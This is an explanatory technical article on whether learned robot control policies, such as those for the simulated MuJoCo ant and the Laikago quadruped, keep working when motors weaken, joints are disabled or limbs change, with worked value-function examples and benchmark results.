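# Robustness of learned control policies to changes in the agent's own dynamics

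## What changes when an agent's own dynamics change?

A control policy is a rule that turns a machine's current situation into commands for its motors. In reinforcement learning, a program learns this rule by trying commands, scoring the results and adjusting the rule towards higher scores. It usually does this on one body, real or simulated, and the resulting rule fits that body's weight, proportions and motor strength even though nobody wrote those quantities into it. If a motor weakens, a joint seizes or a leg breaks, the same commands produce a different movement, and the best way to reach the same objective may change too.

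Engineers care about robustness to changed dynamics because robots wear out and because a simulated robot never quite matches the real one. Researchers who study learned objectives also care, because a system that has learned a habit of movement and one that has learned the movement's purpose can look the same on the original body but behave differently on a changed one.

### The ant and its task

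Much of the research uses the "ant", a four-legged robot simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. Gymnasium's *Ant*, the reference page for the model in a public library of simulated tasks, describes a torso and four two-segment legs, with a hinge at each hip and ankle. The robot is 75 cm tall and weighs 911 grams. A controller sends it eight numbers between −1 and 1, one for each hinge, 20 times per simulated second. The task is to travel forward.

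Reinforcement learning theory describes such a task as a Markov decision process. The *state* s is the information needed to predict what comes next. For the ant, this is the torso's position and tilt, the angle of each hinge, and how fast all of these are changing. The *action* a is the eight commands. The *dynamics*, or transition function, T(s'|s,a), gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. MuJoCo computes the ant's next state from the laws of mechanics and a file that describes the body. A *policy* π(a|s) chooses an action, or a distribution over actions, in each state. The *agent* is the ant together with the policy that drives it.

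The *reward* is the score for one step. By default Gymnasium computes it as

r = 1 + v − 0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖F‖²

The 1 is a bonus for keeping the torso between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the ground; the episode ends if the torso leaves that range. The forward speed v is in metres per second, ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared commands, and F is the contact forces, which Gymnasium clips so that the last term never subtracts more than about 0.04. An ant that moves forward at 1 metre per second with every command at half strength therefore scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 per step, minus the small contact penalty.

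The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, here at most 1,000 steps or 50 simulated seconds. Most algorithms discount it, maximising the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (five seconds, for the ant) counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, and it depends on both the reward and T. Damage to a leg changes T but not the formula for the reward.

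### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

Designers often cannot write down a reward that captures the behaviour they want, but someone can demonstrate it. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce such demonstrations. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, a discriminator network learns to tell the policy's states and actions from the expert's, while the policy network learns to make them indistinguishable. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out that when this works perfectly, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so it is useless as a reward and training produces only a policy.

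*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) assumes that an expert is optimal, or nearly so, and infers a reward that would explain the expert's demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use that reward to train a policy for the same body or a different one. The inferred reward is not unique, because many rewards lead to the same optimal policy, including rewards that differ only by a term known as potential shaping. In general, we cannot distinguish between these rewards using demonstrations from only one body.

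Many of these methods also add *entropy regularisation*. The entropy H(π(·|s)) is high when a policy spreads its choices over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Fu and colleagues define the optimal policy as the one that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The solution picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the expected discounted total of reward and entropy from taking action a in state s. An action whose Q value is one unit below the best is about 2.7 times less likely to be picked, whereas a strict maximiser would never pick it. (In practice, a weight in front of H sets how much randomness the policy keeps; Fu and colleagues use 0.1 for the ant.) This helps IRL because every physically possible demonstration, even a clumsy one, has some probability under every candidate reward, so the learner can search for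 the reward that makes the observed demonstrations most likely. That probability depends on T as well as r, so the evidence about the reward is mixed with the dynamics of the body that produced the demonstrations.

### From command to torque

Each of the ant's hinges has an actuator, and the *gear ratio* determines how strongly it acts. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, an actuator's force is a gain times the command, plus a bias. The simplest type, the "motor", has a gain of 1 and no bias, and the gear then scales the result. For a motor on a hinge this leaves

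torque = gear × command

A command of 0.4 produces a torque of 60 newton metres with a gear of 150 and 0.4 newton metres with a gear of 1. Gymnasium's table lists the eight commands as torques in newton metres, which is literally true only when the gear is 1.

The gear is set in the body file and differs between studies. *Continual Learning of Control Primitives* (2020) lowers it from 120 to 30, and RoboVerse's ant for a different simulation package has a gear of 15 (*Source code for metasim.cfg.robots.ant_metacfg*). Two papers that report scores for "the ant" may therefore have tested robots of quite different strength.

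The standard altered body comes from Fu and colleagues, who trained on an intact ant (the *source body*) and then disabled and shrank its two front legs (producing the *target body*). They don't give gear values, but Arnob (2020), who reused their environments in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists 1 for the disabled joints and 150 for the others. The same command therefore produces 1/150 as much torque at a disabled joint as at the others.

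A policy could make up for a mild weakening by sending larger commands. If the gear fell from 150 to 75, doubling every command would restore the old torques exactly, provided that the old policy never went beyond half strength. At a gear of 1, the commands would have to be 150 times larger, but they are capped at 1, so the policy can reproduce only the torques that the intact ant produced with commands below about 0.007. Larger commands also reduce the reward, because Gymnasium penalizes the command and not the torque. Full commands to the four hinges of two dead legs subtract 2 points per step, as much as they would on healthy legs, and produce almost no movement.

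Arnob describes the disabled joints as roughly 150 times more difficult to move. That is true when the motor moves them, but a low gear does not stiffen a hinge, so the ground or the rest of the body can still bend it. The legs are close to limp, but the ant can still lean on them. In *f-IRL* (2020), which reuses the same code, the retrained ant props itself on them as it crawls.

Shrinking the legs also changes their reach and weight, regardless of gear. Arnob adds that the other two legs were enlarged, a detail missing from Fu and colleagues' own description. The disabled ant therefore differs from the intact one in both motor strength and shape, and its score cannot be used to determine how much of the difficulty comes from each.

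### Other ways in which a body can change

Some experiments change only the agent's shape. *oIRL* (2020) uses a "Big Ant", with all four legs doubled in length, and an "Amputated Ant", with one leg shortened. The motors are unchanged, but the same commands have different effects. When a leg is twice as long, a given torque at the hip produces half the force at the foot, and the foot travels twice as far for each degree of rotation. If the leg is a uniform rod of unchanged thickness, it also has twice the mass and eight times the rotational inertia about the hip.

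*Joint limits* bound the angle of a hinge, whatever the torque. In the RoboVerse file, the hips can turn 40 degrees to either side, and the ankles can move between 30 and 100 degrees. Narrower limits reduce the range of postures the ant can adopt. In the extreme case, a *locked* joint has only one angle, which makes the leg a rigid strut. A *limp* joint turns freely but has no working motor. The command for the hinge does nothing in either case, but a strut still carries weight, while a limp leg may fold under it. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines crippled joints and legs with changes in *mass* and in *damping*, the resistance that grows with speed. With extra mass, the same torque produces less acceleration.

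*Actuator delay* is less visible than any of these. A command takes effect some time after the controller sends it, when the leg has already moved. MuJoCo has supported arbitrary delays since version 3.5.0 of February 2026. The simulator keeps recent commands in a buffer, and the motor uses an old one instead of the newest. With simulation steps of 0.01 seconds, a delay of 0.05 seconds requires five stored samples. Posture and speed are then not enough to predict the next state, because commands already sent have yet to act, so MuJoCo adds the stored history to the physical state. A policy that receives only the present posture lacks some of the information it needs, which is a harder problem than a weak motor.

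### A changed body and a changed world

Fu and colleagues paired the disabled ant with a test in which the agent itself doesn't change. A 2D point has to reach a goal in a small maze. During training it must go around a wall on the left, but at test time the wall has moved and it must go around on the right. On the project's web page, Fu, Luo and Levine present both tasks as cases where the reward stays the same and the dynamics change. Arnob separates them, calling the ant task a change in the agent's dynamics and the maze task a change in the environment's dynamics.

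Both tasks replace T with some other T', so the notation does not show whether a leg or a wall has changed. The two changes affect different parts of T. In the maze, a push to the right moves the point exactly as it did before, except where the wall now stands or used to stand. Everything the policy has learned about steering is still correct, and only the route is wrong. For the disabled ant, the same eight numbers produce different torques in almost every position and posture, so the error enters at every step.

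Arnob describes this as a restriction on the action space, though more exactly it restricts the torques that commands can produce. Arnob's remark that the action dimension stays the same implies that the commands still run from −1 to 1 on all eight hinges. The *agent dynamics* are the part of T that the agent's own joints, limb sizes, masses and actuators determine. A few cases are borderline. A slippery floor leaves every motor intact but weakens the push that a leg can give, and a load strapped to the torso could count as a change to either the agent or its environment.

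### What one can carry to the new body

The most direct approach is to transfer the policy itself. It can run on the disabled ant without further learning because that ant has the same eight commands and the same kinds of measurement as the intact one. It could not run on a body with two fewer hinges, because its output would not fit. But a policy only maps situations to actions chosen for the source body, and does not record why those actions were good. For this reason, Fu and colleagues call a policy a less portable representation than a reward.

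A reward can be carried over instead, whether it was written by a person or inferred with IRL. The reward doesn't specify movements, so a new policy has to be trained with it on the target body. Arnob's reference policies, which learned from the true reward, each trained for a million steps. At Gymnasium's step length, that is about fourteen hours of walking, which is easy to run in a simulator but much harder on a damaged machine.

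A reward can also depend on the body it was designed for. *CrossBFM* (2026), a study of behaviour shared between humanoid robots, includes rewards for lifting the tip of an arm to 1.0 metre or more, which a robot 0.66 metres tall can never earn. The study therefore converts the threshold by matching percentiles. The larger robot's arm tip is below 1.0 metre in 93.8 per cent of about 265,000 frames from 40 recorded motions, so the smaller robot's threshold is the height that its own arm tip is below in 93.8 per cent of its frames. This is sensible, but it requires the designers to decide what the original reward meant. Gymnasium's ant has a milder version of the problem. The bonus stops at a torso height of 1.0 metre, and an ant with much longer legs might exceed that height just by standing up.

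The remaining option is to carry over an adaptation procedure, which infers from experience how the current body behaves and chooses commands to suit. *MATE* (2026) takes this approach with a memory that accumulates the agent's past transitions. One of its tests uses a one-legged hopper with three motorised joints, and the reward for hopping forward is the same in every variant. An adaptation procedure can respond within an episode, without further training. However, it needs training beforehand, usually on a range of bodies, and it may help little on a body far outside that range.

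## Why does the best policy change while the objective stays fixed?

Damage can change which action is best even though every outcome still earns the same reward, because the value of an action depends on the dynamics as well as the reward.

### How the dynamics enter the value of an action

The Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, makes this precise. It gives the value Q(s,a) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on:

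Q(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a) · ( r(s,a,s') + γ max Q(s',a') )

The sum runs over the possible next states s', and the maximum over the actions a' available there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over the states it might lead to. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* explain that only one value function satisfies the optimality equation, and that any policy that always picks an action with the highest value is optimal.

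T affects this value in two ways. It changes the immediate reward if that reward depends on the outcome, as the ant's forward speed does. It also determines which states follow, which matters even when the immediate reward depends only on the current state and action. Since the Q on the right-hand side also depends on T, a weak joint can change the value of actions taken many steps before the robot needs that joint.

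Consider a robot (constructed for illustration) that can run for a reward of 2 per step or walk for a reward of 1. If it falls, it earns nothing more. On the intact body it never falls, so with γ = 0.99 running is worth 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 and walking is worth 100. Now suppose that damage makes the robot fall on a fraction p of its running steps, while walking remains safe. Running is then worth

2 / (1 − 0.99(1 − p))

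This is about 134 if p is 0.5 per cent and 67 if p is 2 per cent. The best policy switches from running to walking when p rises above about 1 per cent. Each step still earns 2 for running and 1 for walking, so only T has changed.

### When the best action stays the same

The optimal policy depends on the ranking of actions, so it stays optimal after any change that leaves each state's best action ranked first. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, and every command it can send now fails at random half the time. Every route takes about twice as long, but the shortest route is still the best.

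Weakening all actions equally can still change how policies rank. When half of all commands do nothing, the delay affects the robot's choices in the same way as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.98. A reward 100 successful steps away then counts for about 14 per cent of an immediate one instead of 37 per cent. The best policy may therefore switch from pursuing a large, distant reward to pursuing a smaller one nearby.

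A change of body leaves the best action unchanged if the gap in value between the best and second-best actions is more than twice the largest change in any action's value. At worst, the best action's value falls by that largest change and the second-best's rises by it, which is not enough to close the gap. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the same reasoning to prove that a system that picks the candidate with the highest predicted value picks correctly if the gap between the best and second-best candidates exceeds twice the largest prediction error.

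This condition is useful for a choice between running and walking, but not for the ant's eight continuous commands. A hip command of 0.401 is almost exactly as good as one of 0.400, so no gap in value separates the best command from those near it, and even slight damage will usually shift it a little. Entropy regularisation makes the policy even more sensitive, because the probability of each action depends on its exact value and not just on its rank. The policy then stays exactly the same only if the values of all actions in a state rise or fall by the same amount. Fu and colleagues use this condition to decide when two rewards produce the same policy, and it works equally well for deciding when two bodies do.

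### A worked example with two legs

The next example, also constructed for illustration, shows how the cost of keeping the old policy grows with the damage. A robot has two legs, which receive commands u₁ and u₂ and have strengths g₁ and g₂. Its speed is g₁u₁ + g₂u₂, and its reward is its speed minus half the summed squared commands:

r = g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ − ½(u₁² + u₂²)

For each unit of command, a small increase in u₁ adds g₁ to the speed and u₁ to the cost, so the best command for each leg equals that leg's strength. If both strengths are 0.8, the best commands are (0.8, 0.8), which give a speed of 1.28 and a cost of 0.64, so the reward is 0.64.

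Now multiply the first leg's strength by k. The old commands cost as much as before but produce a speed of only 0.64k + 0.64, so they earn 0.64k. The best commands are now (0.8k, 0.8), and they earn 0.32(1 + k²). The difference between the two is

0.32(1 + k²) − 0.64k = 0.32(1 − k)²

| Remaining strength k | Old commands earn | Best commands earn | Loss from keeping the old commands | Share of attainable reward lost |
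|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.576 | 0.579 | 0.0032 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.400 | 0.08 | 20% |
| 1/150 | 0.004 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 99% |

The last row uses the ratio of disabled to healthy gear that Arnob lists for the ant. The old policy still sends the disabled leg a command of 0.8, which reduces the reward by 0.32 and produces almost no speed. This loss cancels nearly all the reward from the healthy leg. The best policy stops using the disabled leg and avoids the loss.

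This loss is only the part of the total drop in reward that a better policy could recover. At k = 0.9, the old commands earn 0.064 less than they did on the intact robot, but 95 per cent of that drop is unavoidable because the robot is weaker. At k = 1/150, the drop is 0.636, and a better policy could recover about half of it. A robot that performs much worse after damage may therefore be doing nearly as well as its new body allows.

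Weakening both legs equally can also change the best policy. If both legs in the example keep a fraction k of their strength, the best commands are (0.8k, 0.8k). The balance between the legs is the same, but each command is smaller because the same effort now produces less speed. At k = 0.5, the old commands earn nothing, while the best ones earn 0.16. If the objective did not penalize effort and commands were capped at 1, the best commands would be (1, 1) for any positive leg strengths, even unequal ones.

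In this example, the two legs contribute to speed separately, so weakening one leaves the best command for the other at 0.8. A real robot that pushed harder on one side would turn or tip over, so its healthy legs would have to compensate. A real leg also pushes the robot forward only while its foot is on the ground, and a limp leg can drag. The example lasts a single step, whereas each of the ant's commands changes the posture from which it must act next. The disabled ant in Fu and colleagues' test adopts a different gait, which two independent legs could not reproduce.

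### Small changes over many steps

Quadratic loss also occurs outside the two-leg example. In *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019) study tasks with a fixed number of steps in which the original dynamics apply with probability 1 − ε and different dynamics apply with probability ε, much like a joint that occasionally sticks. They find that if the original task has a unique optimal policy, then as ε rises from zero, that policy's value and the best attainable value initially change at the same rate. The loss from keeping the old policy is the difference between these two values, so it initially grows more slowly than ε.

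The effect of damage depends on whether the optimal policy is unique. Suppose two gaits are equally good on the intact body and the damage affects only one of them. The best attainable value doesn't fall, because the other gait is still available, but a policy that uses the affected gait loses value in proportion to the damage.

A weak motor alters every step slightly instead of a few steps a lot. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study this case for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and command, plus noise, and whose cost is quadratic. They design the best controller for slightly wrong dynamics and run it on the true system. The extra cost is at most a constant times the square of the error in the dynamics, so halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter. But the constant can be very large,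 and the bound holds only when the error is small enough.

Beyond that range, the controller may fail to stabilise the system. In another constructed example, a robot's tilt grows by 20 per cent per step if nothing corrects it. On the intact body, the controller removes an amount equal to the current tilt, which leaves 20 per cent of it. If the motor keeps half its strength, 70 per cent of the tilt remains after each step, and the robot still recovers, though more slowly. Below a fifth of the original strength, the tilt grows until the robot falls. At a tenth, for example, it grows by 10 per cent per step. The loss in the two-leg example could never exceed 0.32, but an unstable robot can lose everything it would have earned after the fall.

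Mania and colleagues compare their controller with an earlier one designed to allow for errors in the dynamics. The earlier controller's guaranteed loss is proportional to the error. This is worse than their controller's guaranteed loss when the error is tiny, but the earlier guarantee covers larger errors. The same trade-off arises with maximin objectives, which select the policy with the best worst-case return over a range of bodies.

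### The simulation lemma

These results cover small changes or special systems. The more general *simulation lemma* bounds how much the value of a fixed policy can change when the dynamics change. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, who published it in 2002. It is usually used to judge how far to trust a policy's score in an imperfect model of the world, but it applies equally to one policy controlling two different bodies.

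Suppose the reward depends only on the state and action and lies between 0 and Rmax. Suppose also that for every state and action, the next-state distributions T and T' are within ε of each other in *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Moving 1 per cent of the probability from one next state to another gives a distance of 0.02, and two distributions with no possible next states in common have a distance of 2.

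Let V(s) and V'(s) be the expected returns of the same policy on the two bodies, starting from state s. Each equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If we subtract one from the other, the immediate rewards cancel. Adding and subtracting γ Σ T'(s'|s,a) V(s') then gives

V(s) − V'(s) = γ Σ (T(s'|s,a) − T'(s'|s,a)) V(s') + γ Σ T'(s'|s,a) (V(s') − V'(s'))

with both terms averaged over the policy's choice of a.

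The first term is the effect of taking one step with the wrong body. V lies between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ), the return from earning the maximum reward forever. Both distributions sum to 1, so subtracting the midpoint of that range from V doesn't change the term. The shifted V is at most Rmax/(2(1 − γ)) in absolute value, so the first term is at most γεRmax/(2(1 − γ)).

The second term carries forward the difference from later steps. If D is the largest difference between V and V' in any state, this term is at most γD. Therefore

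D ≤ γεRmax / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ γεRmax / (2(1 − γ)²)

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much return the agent can lose from a single transition to the wrong state, and the other reflects how many steps there are at which this can happen. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0002 = 49.5, out of a maximum return of 100. By comparison, an error of up to 0.01 in the reward can change the return by at most 0.01/(1 − γ) = 1. If the reward also depends on the next state, as a reward for speed does, the factor γ disappears from the lemma and the bound rises slightly, to 50.

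### Why the bound guarantees little

The lemma therefore allows a loss of up to half the maximum return when half a per cent of the probability shifts at each step. Once ε passes about 0.02, the bound exceeds 100 and no longer rules out any loss.

Part of this is slack in the proof. The derivation lets the same amount of probability go astray at every step, as though probability that had already gone astray could do so again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much probability the two processes still share. At least 1 − ε/2 of the shared part survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ remains. With ε = 0.01, that is about 61 per cent after 100 steps. Assuming the worst for everything outside the shared part, they obtain for Rmax = 1

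D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

With the same numbers, this bound is about 33.1 instead of 49.5. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it exactly, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. In one process, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the other, it moves with probability ε/2 at each step to a state with no reward. The running robot that occasionally falls has the same structure, so damage that shifts half a per cent of the probability can reduce its return by a third of the maximum.

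Most changes are less harmful, and an exact version of the lemma shows why. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course, gives it as

Q − Q' = γ(I − γP')⁻¹(T − T')V

Here Q and Q' are the policy's action values on the two bodies, I is the identity matrix, and P' is the policy's transition matrix on the second body. The factor (T − T')V is the change in the expected value of the next state, and the inverse matrix sums these changes over future steps, with discounting. A change in dynamics therefore does not reduce the policy's return if it only moves the agent between states of equal value or affects only states that the policy never reaches. The lemma does not account for either case, because it assumes that every error leads from the best possible state to the worst.

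L1 distance is also a poor measure for robots. In a simulator without random noise, each command leads to exactly one next state. If a gear falls from 150 to 149, the leg ends each step in a slightly different position. The two next-state distributions don't overlap, so their L1 distance is 2, the same as if the leg were missing. The simulation lemma then gives a bound of 9,900, when the maximum possible value is 100, and even Lobel and Parr's version gives 99. Kern and colleagues' framework also allows measures such as the Kantorovich metric that account for how far apart the states are, but these require extra assumptions about how smoothly values vary between nearby states.

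The loss from using the old policy, π, instead of π*, the best policy for the new body, is often called *regret*. It depends on how well both policies perform on the new body, so even a tight bound on π's value does not determine it. Lobel and Parr split the regret into the change in π*'s value between the two bodies, the difference between π*'s and π's values on the old body, and the change in π's value between the two bodies. The second part cannot be positive, because π was optimal on the old body. The lemma bounds each of the other two, so the regret is at most twice the fixed-policy bound. This limits the regret to 99 out of 100 with the original lemma, or about 66 with the tighter one.

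Measuring how π performs on both bodies would determine only one of these parts. Suppose someone trains a policy on the two-leg robot while its first leg does not work at all. The best commands are (0, 0.8), which earn 0.32. After the leg is repaired, this policy still sends it a command of zero and still earns 0.32. The best policy now earns 0.64, so the old one gets only half of the attainable reward.

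## How well does an unmodified policy work on a changed body?

In experiments, many policies work much better on a changed body than the simulation lemma guarantees, since the lemma doesn't rule out even a small change ruining a policy. Some legged robots can carry heavy loads even though their policies were trained without loads. The same policies fail if their commands take effect about 20 milliseconds late, and a policy moved to a different robot sometimes achieves nothing.

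### Extra mass, delay and weaker motors

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, tested the Laikago, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. They trained policies to trot (diagonal legs swing together) and to pace (legs on the same side swing together) in a simulation where the robot's body never varied. They then made one change at a time, increasing it until the robot could no longer balance for ten seconds.

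The policy does not set torques directly. It chooses a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller computes

torque = 40 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.5 × joint speed

The factor of 40 newton metres per radian is the *proportional gain*. Lowering it has much the same effect as weakening the motor, because the same angle error then produces less torque. Xie and colleagues use it as a stand-in for friction in the motors.

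| Limit of what the policy tolerates | Trot, simulated | Trot, real robot | Pace, simulated | Pace, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Gain, lowered from 40 | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |

The simulated figures are averages over three policies per gait. To avoid damaging the hardware, the researchers tried only one policy per gait on the real robot.

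Earlier projects had often used *dynamics randomisation*, which varies the simulated body at random during training, and typically varied its mass by about 20 per cent. Xie and colleagues report that their pacing policies, trained without it, carried up to twice the mass of the robot's body in simulation. They conclude that their policies tolerate larger modelling errors than the ranges used in earlier work, which is clearly true of mass but less clearly true of the other parameters. When they do randomise the dynamics, they use delays of up to 20 milliseconds and gains as low as 20 for the pacing robot, and the policies trained without randomisation tolerate neither. This mattered little in practice, because the real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds. They report no tests of ground friction, which they had not found to be a significant problem.

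The test also doesn't measure how well the robot walks, so a robot that stays upright passes even if it doesn't follow the commanded speed. The simulator also sometimes overestimated performance. When pacing, the real robot carried less than half the load it carried in simulation.

### Why feedback absorbs moderate changes

The Laikago's joint controllers respond to a load automatically, which a fixed sequence of torques could not do. Suppose a knee needs 8 newton metres to hold the robot up. With a gain of 40, the knee settles 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) short of its target angle, because that error produces 8 newton metres (40 × 0.2). If a load raises the requirement to 12 newton metres, the knee sags until the error is 0.3 radians. If the gain instead falls to 27, the knee also sags until the error is about 0.3 radians, which again produces 8 newton metres. In both cases the leg bends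 about 6 degrees further and the robot keeps standing. The policy can then respond to the new posture by raising the target.

Delay is harder to absorb. Take the earlier example of a robot whose tilt grows by 20 per cent per step unless its controller removes an amount equal to the current tilt. This robot still recovers when its motor loses half its strength. Now leave the motor intact but let each correction arrive one step late, so that it matches the previous tilt instead of the current one:

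next tilt = 1.2 × current tilt − previous tilt

The robot keeps swaying from side to side. If the delayed corrections were half as strong, the swaying would die out, and if they were 10 per cent stronger, it would grow until the robot fell. The Laikago policies tolerated a delay of 17 milliseconds, which is less than the 25 milliseconds between their decisions in training.

Feedback also depends on the policy receiving the right measurements. When Xie and colleagues trained pacing policies without the body's velocity as an input, the sideways push the policies could withstand in simulation fell from 43 to 22 newtons, and the real robot often fell sideways. Policies in an earlier study of the same robot also lacked this measurement and needed further adaptation on the hardware.

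That study also used a much stiffer gain of 220. Xie and colleagues tried 160, because higher values could make the robot unstable. A stiff controller follows its targets more closely, but it also applies more torque in response to an unexpected error. An error of 0.1 radians produces 16 newton metres at a gain of 160, compared with 4 at a gain of 40. The real robot sometimes kicked a foot backwards because the foot landed later than the policy's motion was timed for. In simulation, the stiff trotting policies had carried 18 kilograms on average, twice as much as the soft ones, although this figure varied widely between training runs. A good result on the mass test therefore did not predict success on the real robot.

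Randomising mass, inertia, gain and delay together raised the tolerated delay to about 40 milliseconds, but policies for both designs still failed on the real robot. The randomisation also cut the top speed of the otherwise successful trotting policy from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

Even with good measurements, a policy must give sensible commands in whatever states the change produces. Training shapes a neural network's output only in and near the states the robot visits. Xie and colleagues added random noise of about 0.08 radians (5 degrees) to the target angles during training, so their policies learned to recover from small errors. This probably accounts for some of the policies' tolerance. A limp leg or a much longer delay leads to postures that did not occur in training. A poor command in one of these postures moves the robot even further from those it was trained in, so the next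 command is likely to be worse.

The risk of falling accumulates with each decision, even though errors that the robot can correct do not. A robot with a 1 per cent chance of falling at each decision would stay upright for ten seconds, or 400 decisions, only about 2 per cent of the time.

### Disabled joints and altered limbs

If a joint produces no torque, there is no feedback through it. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests policies on robots with broken joints. Its title is also a common name for the problem of training on one set of dynamics and acting under another. The robots are a simulated arm, an ant and a "half-cheetah" (a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane), each with one joint that ignores its commands. The researchers chose the joint whose loss hurt the unmodified policy most, relative to a policy trained on the broken robot. The results are therefore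 close to the worst case for a single broken joint, and breaking a joint at random would usually do less harm.

The number of broken joints poorly predicts how much the dynamics change. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) reports that freezing the first command alters the ant's dynamics more than the half-cheetah's. Fu and colleagues disable two whole legs of an ant, and a policy trained with GAIL on the intact ant fails on the disabled one.

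Because each group built its own altered robots, their results were hard to compare. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, introduced a shared benchmark, with 80 altered versions of four simulated robots that run or hop. Friction and gravity range from a tenth to five times their normal values. The changes to the ant's body come in three sizes:

| Change to the ant | Original | Easy | Medium | Hard |
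|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip range | −30° to 30° | −24° to 24° | −15° to 15° | −6° to 6° |
| Ankle range | 30° to 70° | 30° to 62° | 30° to 50° | 30° to 38° |
| Leg size, front two or all four | 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The benchmark also includes a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom. In its altered versions, either the index finger and thumb keep between a half and an eighth of their range of movement, or the bones of every finger except the thumb shrink to the same fractions of their original size.

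These levels measure how much the body changes, but the harm to a policy also depends on how it moves. The easy restriction would not affect an ant that swings its hips 20 degrees either way, but the medium one would shorten every stride. Even the hard restriction would not affect an ant with a shuffling gait that needs only 5 degrees. Lyu and colleagues found that a larger change did not always make learning harder, and that almost every method they tried did well on the hard version of the ankle restriction.

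Those methods had all learned from some data on the altered robot, so their scores do not show how well an unmodified policy would perform. The simplest method trains for a million steps on the original robot and then for 100,000 on the altered one, which for the ant is about 83 minutes of practice with the new body. The experiments do show that success on the original robot does not reliably predict success on the altered one. On an ant with half the normal friction, one method performed strongly even though its policy was weak on the original ant, while two others were strong on the original ant and weak on the low-friction one.

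*MOBODY* (2025) and *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still use ODRL's restricted joints and resized limbs. They too are about learning for the altered robot rather than running the old policy unchanged.

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a broader suite of robustness tests, can vary the body over time. In one setting, the torso's length is its original value plus 0.1 × sin(0.2 × iteration number), so it lengthens and shortens about once every 31 iterations. The foot changes in a similar way. Gravity varies uniformly between 9.81 and 19.82, so it averages about 50 per cent stronger than normal. A policy that gets slightly worse everywhere can have the same average score over such a range as one that fails only at the extremes.

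### Moving a policy to a different robot

Moving a policy to a different robot can change the joints, masses and motors all at once. In *Mirage*, Chen, Hari and colleagues (2024) trained policies for a Franka robot arm and ran them on five other arms. Commands for the Franka's joints would not work on an arm with different joints, so these policies command small movements of the gripper instead. In the first experiments, run in simulation, the policies received the exact positions of the gripper and the objects, so they did not have to recognise an unfamiliar arm on camera.

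Chen and colleagues compared two ways of carrying out the commands. In the direct method, the new arm receives the same movement command the Franka would receive, and starts the next command whether or not it has finished the current one. In the other method, a simulator computes where the Franka's gripper would end up, and the new arm keeps moving until its own gripper is very close to that position. The table gives average success rates over the five arms, all fitted with the Franka's gripper.

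| Task | Franka | Other arms, matching the Franka's position | Other arms, direct commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Pick and place a can | 98% | 97% | 87% |
| Stack blocks | 95% | 95% | 49% |
| Assemble two pieces | 96% | 90% | 49% |
| Insert a square peg | 81% | 57% | 8% |

The policy and the arms are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from how each arm responds to a command. On the UR5e arm, success at stacking fell from 96 to 36 per cent. Success at lifting a block hardly falls, because that task leaves more room for error than inserting a peg. Position matching works well for slow tasks, where the arm can take its time, but it would not help a running robot, which cannot wait mid-stride for each leg to catch up.

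Position matching cannot remove every difference. When the arms used their own grippers, success rates typically fell by a further 10 to 25 percentage points, and the three-fingered Jaco succeeded only 1 per cent of the time on the square peg task. Policies that were more reliable on the Franka lost less performance on other arms. Chen and colleagues noticed that these policies left more space around the object and retried after a failed grasp, a form of task-level feedback.

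On real robots, policies that used cameras and position readings succeeded in 60 to 90 per cent of attempts on the Franka, depending on the task, but never on a UR5. Dynamics alone cannot explain the failures, because the UR5's gripper coordinates were rotated by 90 degrees relative to the Franka's and the arm looked different on camera. When Chen and colleagues corrected for the coordinates, the appearance and the response to commands, the policies succeeded in 30 to 90 per cent of attempts on the UR5.

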